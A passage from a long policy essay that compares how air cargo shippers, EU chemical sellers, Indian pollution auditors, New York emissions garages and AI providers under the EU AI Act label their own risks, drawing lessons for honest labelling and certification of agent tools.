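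The dangerous goods statute now punishes reckless violations as well as wilful ones, so SabreTech's winning argument wouldn't work today. But a clerk who honestly mistakes a generator for an empty canister still isn't reckless. Liars are easier to convict because they know the truth, and a witness or document may prove that they knew it. On its own, criminal law would also give companies a reason to keep their staff ignorant, which a duty to train them partly removes.

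### The rules today

As at sea, the shipper must classify, pack and label the goods and certify that they comply. *Hazardous Materials Revision of Requirements for Carriage by Aircraft* (2006), from PHMSA, the agency that writes these rules, separates those requirements from the airline's own duties. Under the federal regulations (eCFR), nobody may offer dangerous goods that don't meet the requirements, and no airline may accept them.

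After the ValuJet crash, the FAA also began to require shippers and freight forwarders to certify that ordinary shipments contained no unauthorised dangerous goods, and to consent to a search. The certification made it harder for shippers who left a dangerous box unlabelled to claim they had simply forgotten, because they had also signed a statement that prosecutors could test.

The maximum civil penalty is $102,348 for each violation, or $238,809 if the violation causes death, serious illness, severe injury or substantial destruction of property, according to eCFR's *Maximum penalties*. Agencies normally raise these amounts each year for inflation, but they remain at 2025 levels because OMB, the White House budget office, cancelled the 2026 adjustment after a government shutdown left agencies without the necessary price data, according to its memo *Cancellation of Penalty Inflation Adjustments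 for 2026*.

Civil penalties apply to "knowing" violations, but the statute counts anyone who would have known the facts by taking reasonable care. A careless company can therefore face a large civil penalty for a false label even if prosecutors could not prove it knew the label was false.

Proposed penalties vary widely. In March, the FAA (2026) proposed $260,000 against World Event Promotions for three shipments of lithium battery packs. UPS staff found one of the packages smoking, with a hole burned in it. In September, the FAA (2026) proposed $67,500 against MIA Solutions for 17 shipments of wireless earbuds. The penalties come to about $87,000 and $4,000 per shipment. If a false label saved the shipper $100 per shipment (an invented figure), the FAA would have to catch about one shipment in 870 to deter it at the higher rate, and one in 40 at the lower. Both companies could still contest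 the proposals.

Even companies that are experts in a product can face penalties for shipping it undeclared. The FAA (2025) proposed a $60,000 penalty against LG Energy Solution, a battery manufacturer, over five undeclared lithium-ion batteries that burst into flames at a FedEx sorting centre. LG almost certainly knew that lithium batteries are dangerous goods, but whoever packed the box may not have.

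### Why airlines have to report what they find

Suppose a parcel carrier opens a torn box marked "phone accessories" and finds loose batteries. If the decision were left to the carrier, it could return the box, warn the customer and keep the account open. The customer could then switch to a competitor, as dishonest shippers can at sea.

The law requires the carrier to notify the FAA as soon as practicable. The notice must include the shipper's name and what was wrong, according to eCFR's *Reports of discrepancies*. For undeclared cargo, the carrier must also send a detailed report to PHMSA within 30 days, according to FAA's *Mandatory and Voluntary Incident Reporting*. The FAA can then connect one carrier's discovery with another's, and it says one purpose of the reports is to identify repeat offenders. If one carrier finds undeclared cargo in a torn box, its report can lead to a penalty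 and make the shipper's next false label riskier, whichever carrier it uses. A host that catches a delete tool marked read-only can disconnect it, but MCP doesn't require the host to tell anyone, so the next host has to discover the false label for itself.

The FAA depends heavily on these reports. In 1994 and 1995, it opened more than 1,000 cases over undeclared dangerous goods, and only five began with its own random inspections, according to the NTSB. Airlines reported the rest. FAA inspectors couldn't open a suspicious package themselves and had to ask the airline to do it. Those figures are 30 years old, but detection is still difficult. FreightWaves' *FAA fines companies $430K for sending unsafe hazmat shipments to airlines* (2026) notes that there are few ways to physically check for undeclared lithium batteries.

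Carriers have a financial reason not to report a good customer. If a customer brings in $50,000 of profit a year and would leave if reported, the carrier would make more money by keeping quiet unless the FAA had about a 49% chance of finding out, even if the carrier faced the maximum penalty. For an intact box that one employee happened to open, the chance is probably far lower. But the customer's threat to leave is weaker because any other carrier would have the same duty to report. The carrier also has a strong interest in keeping batteries that might catch fire off its aircraft.

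The thousand cases show that many airlines did report discoveries, but not how many discoveries they left unreported. In a typical case, a package had broken open or was leaking, which is hard to hide when many warehouse workers can see it. An undeclared battery that arrives safely in a sealed box is usually not discovered, so there is nothing to report.

Some airlines do report less dramatic discoveries. In July, Chaney (2026), who works for Qatar Airways, asked regulators about correctly labeled but undeclared goods that staff had found in the cargo store before loading. The airline was already reporting such cases to the FAA and wanted to know whether it had to file a second report. Under the FAA's guidance, undeclared cargo requires both reports, which means a little more paperwork for the carrier that checked its cargo.

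### Leniency for those who own up

A report about a customer can also reveal the airline's own mistake. If a box has a hazard label but no declaration, the airline's staff arguably should have refused it at the counter. An airline that expects a fine for that mistake has another reason not to report the customer.

The FAA's voluntary disclosure programme lets an airline report its own violation without a civil penalty, provided it follows the required process. This avoids the problem with Ocean Network Express's $15,000 charge for corrections, which can make it cheaper to stay silent than to correct an error. An airline that reports itself only has to spend time fixing the problem and filling in the forms.

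However, the programme is for airlines, not shippers. An exporter who realises too late that a parcel contains batteries can't use it, even though the exporter wrote the label and may be the only one who knows it is false.

Individuals involved in carrying dangerous goods by air can also report a mistake or near miss confidentially to NASA, which doesn't punish them. This suits people like SabreTech's mechanics, who knew about the missing caps but couldn't get their supervisors to act. But NASA uses the reports mainly to study hazards and share lessons, so a mechanic who wanted to keep a particular box off a flight would still have to tell the shipping clerk.

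## Chemicals in Europe: companies classify, and the state overrides for the worst hazards

Companies that sell chemicals in the European Union write their own danger labels, much as shippers declare their own cargo. They report their classifications to a public inventory, so anyone can see where firms selling the same substance disagree. For cancer and some other serious hazards, the EU can overrule them with a classification that every seller must use.

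### How a company classifies a substance

The EU's Classification, Labelling and Packaging Regulation (CLP) makes the manufacturer or importer responsible for getting the label right. Its criteria come largely from the Globally Harmonized System, a United Nations scheme of shared hazard classes, symbols and warning phrases. Countries choose which parts of the scheme to adopt, and the EU leaves out category 5, the mildest category for poisoning by a single dose, according to a 2025 presentation by the European Chemicals Agency (ECHA). A product can therefore carry a poison warning elsewhere but not in the EU.

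A company that wants to import a solvent first gathers the available evidence, such as published studies and its supplier's test results. CLP requires new tests only for physical hazards such as flammability, so the company can rely on existing evidence for health hazards.

It then compares the evidence with the criteria for each hazard class. For poisoning by mouth, the usual measure is the LD50, the dose that kills half of the test animals, in milligrams per kilogram of body weight. A result above 50 and up to 300 puts the solvent in category 3, and the label needs a skull and crossbones, the word "Danger" and the phrase "Toxic if swallowed". A result above 300 and up to 2,000 puts it in category 4, and the label needs an exclamation mark, "Warning" and "Harmful if swallowed". The company repeats this for the other hazard classes, prints the label and notifies ECHA of the classification.

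A company with no data on a hazard doesn't classify the solvent for it. Under MCP's defaults, by contrast, a host should treat an unlabelled tool as destructive. Under CLP alone, a company could keep a warning off its label by not looking for the danger. A second EU law, REACH, limits this by making companies register any substance they make or import at a tonne or more a year, and provide more safety data for larger quantities.

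A milder classification can spare a company much more than an unattractive hazard symbol. Case studies for the European Commission show how a classification triggers duties under other laws, including those on workers' safety, waste and sites where a major accident could happen. In the deterrence condition, s includes all the duties the company avoids.

### The official classification

The EU's official label, called a harmonised classification, mainly covers cancer, genetic damage that parents can pass on, harm to fertility or unborn children, and allergy of the airways. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2024/2865* (2024), which revised CLP, extended the label to substances that disrupt hormones and several groups of chemicals that persist in the environment. Active ingredients in pesticides and biocides also need a harmonised classification.

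A national authority can propose an official classification, and the European Commission can ask ECHA or the European Food Safety Authority to prepare a proposal. A company can also make a proposal, but only for a hazard on which the substance has no official entry yet. A company with new evidence against an existing entry must take that evidence to a national authority.

Once an official entry applies, companies may no longer decide for themselves how to classify the hazards it covers, but they still classify the substance's other hazards. A drum can therefore carry an official warning about cancer next to the company's own warning about skin irritation.

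The procedure is slow. If an authority submitted a proposal in January 2027, ECHA's Committee for Risk Assessment would have 18 months, until July 2028, to adopt an opinion. The Commission should then act "preferably" by the end of the next calendar year, 2029. Companies usually get another 18 months to comply, so the new label could become compulsory in mid-2031, four and a half years after the proposal, not counting the time needed to prepare it.

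The official list has more than 4,000 entries, while companies had notified 205,900 substances by 2021. The comparison is rough because one entry can cover a whole family of substances, but companies classify the great majority themselves.

Some of the gaps concern serious hazards. Between 2008 and 2021, EU authorities used REACH to confirm 67 substances as hormone disruptors or as persistent chemicals of the most worrying kinds. ECHA guessed, with very high uncertainty, that there were at least 1,650 such substances. At about five a year, confirming the rest would take roughly 300 years. The real pace should be faster, because authorities were already assessing another 1,113. Meanwhile, companies had no general duty under CLP to identify these hazards. Citing national authorities' limited resources for writing proposals as one reason, the European Parliament and Council let the Commission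 ask the two agencies to write them and encouraged proposals for groups of similar substances.

### When many firms label the same substance

When ECHA (2012) opened the inventory to the public, it pointed out that some companies had classified the same substance differently and that it hadn't checked the quality of their entries. Companies that notify the same substance have to "make every effort" to agree on one entry, according to slides by ECHA (2013).

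ECHA's *A study to gather insights on the drivers, barriers, costs and benefits* (2017), which consultants wrote for the agency, reported that 59% of companies had several notified classifications for a single substance. In 2021, ECHA reported that 78.4% of notified substances had only one self-classification, and concluded that the situation had improved. But the first figure counts companies and the second counts substances, so comparing them can't show whether companies agree more often than before.

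The 2021 figure means that 21.6% of substances, or about 44,500, have conflicting entries. It probably makes companies look more consistent than they are, because a substance with only one notifier can't have a conflict. If half of the substances had a single notifier (an invented share), 43% of the others would have conflicting entries. This may also explain why *Classification and Labelling Inventory (C&L)*, from the German accident insurers' association (DGUV), instead warns users that most substances have numerous classifications. Its readers probably look up common workplace chemicals, which many firms sell.

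Matching entries don't prove that a classification is accurate, because companies can register a substance jointly under REACH, and many entries may rest on a single assessment. The Irish regulator encourages companies to use the inventory to reach agreement (HSA's *C&L Inventory*). This helps when the most common entry is right, but it can also spread a mistake, as a bad template does among tool authors.

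Conflicting classifications alone can't identify the dishonest firms. For example, a hundred companies might sell the same solvent, which two laboratories have tested with slightly different results.

| Companies | Classification they notify | Evidence they hold |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | Toxic if swallowed | A test with an LD50 of 280 |
| 25 | Harmful if swallowed | Another test with an LD50 of 320 |
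| 10 | Toxic if swallowed; may cause cancer | The test with an LD50 of 280, and 0.2% benzene in their product |
| 5 | Harmful if swallowed | The test with an LD50 of 280 |

The first 85 companies all followed their evidence. Two honest laboratories can easily get 280 and 320, and the limit of 300 falls between them. The ten with the cancer warning are also right, because benzene causes cancer and 0.1% of it is enough to require the warning. Their solvent comes from a dirtier process, so it is more dangerous than the others'.

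Only the last five have underclassified, because they chose the milder label despite holding the less favourable test. The inventory groups identical classifications, as ECHA's *C&L Inventory* explains, so a visitor would see 30 companies that declare "harmful if swallowed" but couldn't tell which 25 had a test to support it. DGUV notes that the inventory usually doesn't show why classifications differ, and that some entries may be wrong because the company lacked data.

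Sellers may also classify the same substance differently because its physical state differs, because they disagree over the same evidence, or because nobody has updated an old entry, according to the European Parliament and Council. A metal can be harmless as a solid block and dangerous as a fine powder, so two sellers who classify it differently may both be right. An obsolete entry is wrong even if its author was honest and careful when writing it.

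A company that makes less than a tonne of a substance a year and decides it isn't hazardous doesn't have to notify ECHA. If that decision is wrong, there may be no entry to compare with other companies' classifications. The air cargo reports to the FAA have the same weakness, because they cover boxes that broke open but not those that arrived intact.

### What inspectors and file checks find

Inspectors from several European countries checked 3,391 hazardous mixtures in a joint project and found that companies had classified or labelled 44% of them incorrectly. *Is industry really classifying and labelling hazardous mixtures incorrectly*, a response to that figure, raises two objections to the sample. Even if the EU market had only a million hazardous mixtures, the inspectors would have checked 0.34% of them. The number checked in each country might also be unrelated to the size of its chemical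 industry.

The small share of mixtures checked matters less than which countries they came from. A random sample of 3,391 mixtures would give the failure rate to within about two percentage points, whether the market held one million mixtures or ten million. But even a large sample can mislead if its countries don't represent the whole market. If inspectors also targeted companies they already suspected, the 44% would overstate the problem across the market.

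The 44% figure also combines very different faults. A label can lack a symbol even though the company classified the mixture correctly. The same critic notes that the inspectors' questionnaire was ambiguous about companies that declare more hazards than the official classification requires. If those companies were counted as non-compliant, the total would include over-declaration as well as underclassification. The figure is therefore good evidence that labels often contain errors, but a poor estimate of how many companies hide a danger.

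The registration files behind the labels can also be deficient. BEUC (2017), the European consumers' organisation, cites ECHA's evaluation report for 2013 as showing that more than 60% of registrations were incomplete or inadequate. The figure comes from compliance checks, in which ECHA compares a company's registration file with the data the law requires. ECHA checks only selected files, so the rate may not apply to all registrations, and BEUC quoted it to argue for tougher enforcement. The result is also 13 years old. A label based on an incomplete file may still be correct, but a company can't warn about a hazard on which it has no data, and the missing study might have required a stronger label.

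Each member state sets its own penalties. Depending on the country, an inspector may give advice, order a correction, stop sales or seek a fine, and these differ greatly as deterrents. The Commission estimates that redesigning a label to comply with CLP costs an average of €388 for a substance and €475 for a mixture. If the only consequence of underclassifying a mixture is an order to correct the label, a company with a 10% chance of being inspected (an invented figure) expects to lose €47.50. A dishonest company pays later, if at all, what an honest one paid at the start, and in the meantime it avoids the other duties that come with the stronger classification.

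Authorities have even less power over a seller abroad. The European Parliament and Council concede that they couldn't enforce CLP against companies outside the EU that sold chemicals online directly to the public. Since 1 July 2026, a business established in the EU has had to take responsibility for each product and appear on its label. This gives inspectors someone to fine. MCP has no such person when a tool's author publishes under a throwaway name. But inspectors still have to find the product, and an overseas seller who ignores the rest of CLP may ignore this rule too.

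### A duty to explain the milder label

To make the inventory more useful, the 2024 revision also requires a company to give ECHA its reason if its classification for any hazard class differs from the most severe one already in the inventory, even if its own is more severe. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2025/2439* (2025) postponed other parts of the revision but kept this duty's start date of 1 July 2026.

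In the solvent example, the 25 companies with the second test could truthfully answer that it gave an LD50 of 320. The five that had underclassified would have to invent a reason or correct the label. A written lie is easier to prove than a wrong category, as with the certificates that American shippers sign for ordinary air cargo. The companies without benzene would probably have to explain why they had no cancer warning, because ten others had declared one. So one severe entry can create paperwork for 90 competitors, most of whom have done nothing wrong.

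Companies may sometimes overstate hazards, since copying the most severe existing label spares them from explaining a milder one. Requiring them to justify a new, more severe entry limits this a little, but it also means extra paperwork for the first company that discovers a danger. Both drawbacks are small compared with the value of knowing why classifications differ, provided that someone reads the explanations.

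It isn't clear how many people will be able to see the reasons. The European Parliament's summary of the original 2022 proposal lists publishing them among the measures to strengthen companies' incentives, and the final law's preamble favours making all notified information public. Yet the list of what ECHA must publish includes the notifier's identity and the date of the latest update, but not the reasons. If ECHA doesn't publish them, a competitor who knows that the LD50 is 280 can't challenge the explanation.

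Publishing companies' names should still help, because until now a company that wanted to settle a disagreement often couldn't tell whom to contact. A company that uses the stronger label also has a motive to complain about a competitor that doesn't. Companies can ask to keep their names confidential for commercial reasons, and ECHA must use automated screening and random manual checks to look for unjustified requests. When ECHA considers an entry wrong or obsolete, it must now ask the notifier to correct it, though the article sets no deadline for a reply.

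The EU has relaxed other parts of the revision. Companies would have had six months to update a label after learning that a product needed a more severe classification, but a simplification package known as Omnibus VI extends this to 15 months. Buyers of some products could therefore see the old, milder label for nine months longer. Dobler (2026), in *Chemikalien-Omnibus*, puts the package's savings at €363 million or more.

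Negotiators agreed on the package in June 2026. They kept a requirement that labels be readable for consumers, according to the European Parliament's *Chemicals* (2026). Parliament gave its final approval on 22 October (Premium Beauty News' *EU* (2026)), and ministers approved it in November. The Brussels Times' *EU governments back new packaging laws to balance market ease and safety* (2026) reports that the postponed rules will start in January 2030 instead of January 2028, and that the EU should publish the new law before the end of this year. Its account of the changes doesn't mention the duty to give reasons.

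EEB (2025), a federation of environmental groups, opposed the package together with four other organisations. They called its rationale "fundamentally flawed", partly because the Commission had used a detailed impact assessment in 2022 to justify the rules it now wanted to relax. That is a fair criticism of the Commission's consistency, but it doesn't settle whether six months was enough time for a small company to change hundreds of labels.

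### Should the state classify more substances?

A manufacturer knows what is in its solvent, which impurities its process leaves and what its own tests found. It can also label a new product before the first sale, while an official classification takes years. More than 200,000 substances are on the market, along with far more mixtures, so no agency could assess them all in advance. Companies supply much of the evidence even for the official list.

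But these arguments support letting companies write the first label more than letting them make the final decision. Cancer may appear decades after exposure, so customers can't easily discover that a label was wrong and sue the company responsible. An official classification also means that authorities examine the evidence once, instead of a hundred sellers doing it separately, and that the five who chose the milder label lose their advantage. So it makes sense that the EU reserves the slow official procedure mainly for hazards where a mistake is serious and hard to notice.

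Official labels can be too broad. A harmonised classification applies to every physical form of a substance unless the entry limits it, and a company with good evidence that its own form is safer can't simply change the label. Classifying whole groups of substances together, as the 2024 revision encourages, could also give a harmless substance the same warning as the dangerous ones in its group. To limit this risk, the law allows grouping only when authorities can reliably predict each substance's properties from the others in the group. Without groups, though, a company could replace a classified substance with a similar one that nobody had assessed yet.

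The officials also face pressure. During the debate on the revision, some proposed amendments would have brought social and economic considerations into classification. HEAL (2023), a health group, argued that these didn't belong there because CLP only identifies hazards. HEAL was right, since the cost of a warning doesn't affect whether a substance causes cancer. But under EU cosmetics law, classification as a carcinogen can force a product off the market, so manufacturers have a strong reason to dispute the classification itself. A host that blocks every tool marked destructive would give tool developers a similar reason to dispute that label.

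A directory of agent tools could copy the inventory's comparison more easily than its official list. Several servers may offer the same operation, such as Railway's volumeDelete, and the directory could ask any author whose label is milder than the others to explain why. An official classification works for benzene because the cancer hazard doesn't change. Railway made its API deletions recoverable within days of the PocketOS incident, but if updating an official label took four and a half years, they would still be listed as irreversible.

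## When the labelled firm pays the assessor: the Gujarat audit experiment

Outside assessors have a reason to be lenient when the company they assess chooses and pays them. Economists measured how much this matters in Gujarat, an industrial state in western India, where auditors assessed factories. The auditors' reports served as danger labels for the state's pollution regulator, which could close a plant or cut off its electricity.

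### How plants bought a clean report

Gujarat's High Court introduced the audits in 1996 to make up for weak government inspections. Each plant with a high potential to pollute had to hire a private auditor, who visited three times a year, measured the plant's smoke and waste water, and reported to the plant and the regulator. Because the court foresaw the conflict of interest, it barred audit firms from auditing the same plant for more than three years in a row, and auditors who filed false reports could lose their licences.

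These safeguards didn't work. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues estimated in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013) that a proper audit of a textile plant cost about 40,000 rupees ($800 at the time). Plants paid about 24,000 on average, and both plants and auditors said a report could cost as little as 10,000. At those prices, many auditors can't have taken all the measurements. The regulator considered the reports so unreliable that it barely reviewed them.

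The researchers sent independent teams to measure the same pollutants at the same places soon after the auditors' visits. The table shows the results for airborne particles from boiler chimneys at plants under the old system.

| Particle reading | Auditors' reports | Independent measurements |
|---|---|---|
| Above the legal limit | 7% | 59% |
| Between 75% and 100% of the limit | 73% | 19% |
| Below 75% of the limit | 20% | 22% |

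Honest measurement errors would make some readings too high and others too low. The auditors' readings bunched just below the limit, where a plant passes without looking suspiciously clean. The independent readings didn't bunch there, so the pattern didn't come from plants cleaning up just enough to comply, or from officials setting the limit where most plants already were.

A few plants were much cleaner than their auditors reported, probably because it takes work to document a very low reading. An auditor could report a number just below the limit for any plant without measuring anything, much as a publisher of MCP tools can fill in annotations from a template. Across all pollutants, 56% of the independent readings were within the limits, compared with 85% of the auditors' readings.

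### Four changes at once

The trial covered all 473 plants in the regions of Ahmedabad and Surat that were due for this kind of audit. A lottery put 233 of them under a new system for 2009 and 2010, and the other 240 kept the old one.

Under the new system, a plant had to accept an auditor whom the researchers assigned at random. A central fund paid the auditor 45,000 rupees whatever the auditor reported, which covered the cost of real measurements and left a small profit. Staff from engineering colleges then visited unannounced to re-measure a random 20% of the readings. The colleges were licensed for a different class of plant, so they weren't competing with the auditors they checked.

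In the second year, the researchers also tied auditors' pay to accuracy. They ranked auditors by how well their readings matched the colleges', and paid the most accurate half 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

A 20% chance of a check is a bigger threat to an auditor who falsifies many reports. If an auditor falsified ten and each had an independent 20% chance of a check, there was an 89% chance that the colleges would re-measure at least one. A low ranking then cut the auditor's pay for every audit, including those nobody had checked.

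Auditors under the new system were about 80% less likely to falsely report a reading as within the limit. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, including 15 of the 34 in the second year. These firms reported more pollution at plants assigned to them by lottery than at plants that had hired them, so the improvement didn't come from honest auditors replacing dishonest ones. Some cheating continued under the new system, where 39% of auditors' readings for airborne particles were just below the limit, compared with 14% of independent readings.

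The plants also polluted less. *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, by J-PAL, the research network behind the trial, reports a 28% reduction. It came almost entirely from the dirtiest plants, and the share of readings within the limits hardly changed. This is probably because a plant slightly over the limit had little to fear from an honest report. The regulator threatened closure or cut off utilities in fewer than 10% of cases when a reading was slightly over the limit, but in more than 70% when it was over ten times the limit.

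The estimated effect on pollution is less certain than the effect on false reports because it depends heavily on a few extremely dirty plants under the old system. It shrinks by a third to a half when the researchers cap the highest readings, although they had good reasons to think those readings were real. They also estimate that the new system costs about $1,300 per plant and has benefits of about $7,300, but they describe these numbers as "far from definitive".

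### Which of the changes mattered

The trial can't show how much each change contributed, because the researchers introduced most of them together. They had too few plants to test each one separately, and they argue that the parts depend on each other. Without checks, an auditor could keep the higher fee and still sell the plant a clean report. If plants could choose their auditors, auditors could still win clients by being known as lenient. And an auditor assigned at random would have to skimp on the measurements if the fee didn't cover them.

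The accuracy bonus started a year later, so there is some evidence of its separate effect. Reported pollution had been falling at plants under the new system but jumped when the bonus began, while it stayed flat at plants under the old system. This suggests that the bonus made auditors more honest, though something else could have changed at the same time.

But money can't have been the only reason. The researchers estimate that an auditor who invented every reading would save about 26,000 rupees per plant in travel and laboratory costs. Falling from the top half of the ranking to the bottom quarter cost only 17,500. Auditors had also become more truthful in the first year, before the bonus existed. They probably feared that the regulator would drop them from the scheme or take away their licences.

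The blogger gulzar05 (2015) doubted that anyone needed an expensive trial to learn that independent auditors are more honest than auditors whom the plant chooses and pays. The blogger also called the old system a straw man, since some Indian states already assigned auditors at random for small public works such as school buildings. That is a fair objection to any claim that the idea was new, but Gujarat had kept the old system for 13 years although everyone involved considered it unreliable, and the blogger credited the trial with creating the momentum for reform.

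The same research project also studied a more obvious remedy, which was to have the regulator inspect plants more often. According to a grant summary on Grantome, this improved compliance only modestly and at high cost, because officials had to inspect and threaten many plants to get a few to clean up.

### What India adopted

In 2015, Gujarat began using software to assign auditors at random across the state, so neither the auditor nor the regulator has any choice in the assignment. Harvard Gazette's *Pilot project prompts pollution control reforms in Indian state* reports that the new guidelines also require someone to double-check the auditors' work. J-PAL's account says that plants pay a fixed fee for the audit. Plants are therefore paying for their own audits again, but they can't choose the auditor or bargain over the fee.

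Nobody seems to have published a measurement of how honest the reports have been since then. The trial lasted only two years, and Duflo and colleagues warn that over a longer period the people who re-check the readings might start to collude with the auditors.

India's national rules adopt less of the trial's design. The Ministry of Environment, Forest and Climate Change (2025) issued the Environment Audit Rules in August 2025. They require random assignment and bar auditors from having a financial interest in the projects they audit. But they also list audits "upon assignment by the project proponent", the company behind the project, among an auditor's tasks. It isn't clear how this fits with random assignment. The rules leave fees to later guidelines. They also require the supervising agency to monitor auditors' performance, but don't specifically require it to re-measure anything.

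Even accurate reports may achieve less elsewhere in India than in Gujarat, where the regulator cut off utilities to about 10% of the plants in the year before the trial. Mongabay India's *External auditors to supplement monitoring efforts of pollution authorities* (2025) reports that almost half of the posts at state pollution boards were vacant and the boards often depend on other authorities to close a plant.

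### Garages that compete for drivers

In New York State, private garages test cars' emissions, and drivers choose the garage. In *Customer-Driven Misconduct*, Bennett, Pierce and colleagues (2013) analysed 28 million tests done at 11,423 sites between 2007 and 2010. They compared pass rates at sites with different numbers of rivals within 0.2 miles, adjusting for neighbourhood and each car's model, age and mileage.

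Each extra rival was associated with a rise of about 0.09 percentage points in the pass rate. Only 7% of tests were fails, so that rise amounts to about one in 80 fails. The first rival seemed to have about three times the effect of the average one. Bennett and colleagues estimate that at least 39,000 more tests would have been fails over the four years if no site had had a rival that close.

These figures are observational, and garages choose where to open, so something other than competition might explain them. But the pattern fits well with garages being lenient to attract customers. Sites that tested only their own fleets, such as those of police departments and universities, didn't become more lenient when rivals were nearby. Nearby rivals also didn't affect the pass rate for luxury cars, whose owners are less likely to switch garages.

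Nearby rivals raised the pass rate for models up to 2000, where cheating was easier, but had almost no effect on later models. A mechanic can erase the faults stored in a car's computer, but the car then needs some driving before it completes its self-checks. The rules allowed two incomplete checks for the older cars and only one for the newer ones.

The state fixed the price of a test at about $27 around New York City and $11 elsewhere, so garages couldn't attract drivers by charging less. They had much more to gain from repairs. Bennett and colleagues cite an estimate of $2,200 a year for servicing and repairing one model of Jeep, about half of which would be the garage's gross margin. If, say, one in ten of these customers left after an honest fail, each such fail would cost the garage an average of $110 a year, several times the price of the test. New York fixed the fee, as the Gujarat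 trial did, but this didn't remove the conflict of interest because drivers could still take their repairs elsewhere.

New garages, which had few regular customers, responded to nearby rivals about four times as strongly as established garages did. A new certifier of agent tools would face similar pressure if developers could choose their certifier.

### When reputation keeps assessors honest

The usual reply is that an assessor with a bad reputation will lose business, and there is some evidence for this. A study summarised in CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are Corporate Misdeeds Deterred by Market Competition?* (2023) found that companies that misbehaved did worse in their markets afterwards, but only if they faced competitive pressure. This needn't contradict the New York results. Customers have a reason to leave a company that cheats them, but the driver of a heavily polluting car benefits from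 a lenient test, and the pollution harms other people.

Reputation did have some value in Gujarat. A companion paper, *What Does Reputation Buy?* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013), compared 17 audit firms that plants had hired under the old system. Fifteen of them reported less pollution, on average, than the independent teams found, though the difference was statistically clear for only seven. The more accurate firms seemed to earn more, and their clients faced fewer costly penalties. A plant whose auditor was at the 75th percentile for accuracy had 22% fewer costly penalties than one whose auditor was at the 25th.

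The researchers think that cleaner plants hired accurate auditors to show the regulator they had nothing to hide. This could work because the regulator knew which auditors were good, according to its head. With only 17 firms, the evidence is weak, and the difference in pay could be due to chance. Even if the explanation is right, these few good auditors didn't stop others from selling false reports to dirtier plants.

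Assessors should have more reason to protect a reputation for accuracy when their repeat customers are the people who rely on the labels. In Gujarat, the plants paid for the reports that the regulator relied on. If the companies that run agents paid for tool reviews, a reviewer that missed a dangerous tool would risk losing the customers it had misled.

Those customers also have to notice the mistake, and they can't see it from the label alone. They will notice if a tool marked read-only deletes their files, but perhaps never if a search tool quietly copies their data to another company.

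It also helps to have few assessors, because users can remember their names and each has more future business to lose. Credit rating agencies are usually paid by the companies they rate, and Bennett and colleagues cite a study which found that ratings rose after a third large agency entered the market. But Duflo and colleagues point out that recent American experience shows assessors can't be relied on to report accurately without regulatory oversight, even in very concentrated markets.

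### A checklist for third-party labels

The two cases suggest four questions to ask about any outside assessor.

| Question | Gujarat, old system | Gujarat, trial | New York garages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the assessor? | The plant | A lottery | The driver |
| Who pays? | The plant, at a price it negotiates | A central fund, at a fixed rate | The driver, at a fixed price, and later for repairs |
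| Who re-checks the work? | Almost nobody | Engineering colleges, for 20% of readings | State officials, with nearly 7,000 audits in 2010 |
| What does accuracy earn? | Fewer clients, apart from some clean plants | Higher pay | Fewer returning customers |

Who chooses the assessor probably matters most, because a firm that can switch assessors can reward leniency even when the fee is fixed. The OpenAI and Anthropic directories avoid this problem, but a market of independent certifiers could reintroduce it.

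Any review of how an assessor is paid should include everything else it sells to the same client. *Outsider Oversight* (2022), a paper on auditing AI systems, cites the Gujarat trial to argue that the audited company shouldn't choose or pay its auditor. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) notes that other professions often set a threshold for financial dependence on a client at 10% or 15% of an audit firm's annual fees. Such a threshold would do little to protect against bias at the New York garages, where no single driver brought in much revenue but nearly all of them wanted to pass.

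Re-checks need to be random and unannounced, and done by someone who isn't competing for the assessor's clients. For agent tools, a second team could test a sample of certified tools from ordinary user accounts, and the certifier's pay could depend on how often its labels matched the second team's findings. The certifier should lose money for overstating a danger as well as for missing one. Otherwise, it could protect its pay by labelling every tool destructive.

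## What European law does when an AI provider understates the risk

The EU's Artificial Intelligence Act gives outside assessors only a small role. The provider of an AI system, usually the company that develops it and sells it under its own name, decides for itself whether the system is "high-risk". If it is, the provider must meet requirements on testing, record-keeping, accuracy and human oversight. A provider that wrongly decides its system is not high-risk saves the cost of meeting them.

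Another law, the new Product Liability Directive, lets people claim compensation for harm from defective products, including software placed on the market after 9 December 2026. Lawmakers wrote neither law with tool annotations in mind, so how the two laws apply to a false tool label is partly a matter of interpretation.

### How a provider exempts itself

Annex III of the AI Act lists high-risk uses in eight areas, such as employment, education and policing. A system intended for a listed use is high-risk unless the provider concludes that the system meets at least one of the four conditions in Article 6(3). The examples in the table come from the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026).

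| Condition | Could qualify | Wouldn't qualify |
|---|---|---|
| The system performs a narrow procedural task | Sorts school applications by the grade applied for | Marks documents as "useful" or "less useful" |
| It improves finished human work | Flags contradictions in a finished report | Offers a substantially different solution |
| It detects departures from earlier decisions | Shows officials where past eligibility checks were inconsistent | Proposes outcomes for live cases |
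| It prepares for an assessment | Finds the relevant legal provisions | Recommends a decision on the case |

The four conditions are settled law, but the examples are only the Commission's reading of them. The guidelines aren't binding, and the Commission doesn't appear to have adopted a final version since its consultation closed in July.

A provider can't exempt a listed system that profiles people, for example by predicting how well they will do a job. It can exempt any other listed system that meets one of the conditions, without a separate test of whether the system could still do harm.

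A provider that claims the exemption has to write down its reasons before release (Article 6(4)) and register the system in an EU database (Article 49(2)). But these duties apply only if the system's purpose is on the list of high-risk uses. A provider that describes its product as having some other purpose needs no exemption, so it files nothing, and regulators lack even the record of the system's purpose that they would have for an exempted system.

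### When an authority disagrees

The European Commission's *Article 80* requires a national market surveillance authority to evaluate a system when it has sufficient reason to doubt an exemption. If the authority finds that the system is high-risk, it orders the provider to comply and can set a deadline. A provider faces a fine if it misses the deadline, or if it misclassified the system "in order to circumvent" the requirements, even if it then complies.

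This lets a provider correct an honest mistake, whereas one shipping line charges $15,000 for a correction. It is less clear whether an authority could also fine the provider for the period when its system didn't meet the requirements.

To punish a deliberate misclassification, the authority has to show what the provider intended. American prosecutors found it hard to prove SabreTech's state of mind, but the AI provider's written assessment should help. If the assessment describes a system that only prepares information, while the sales brochure describes one that picks the best candidates, the authority has good evidence that the provider knew the assessment was wrong.

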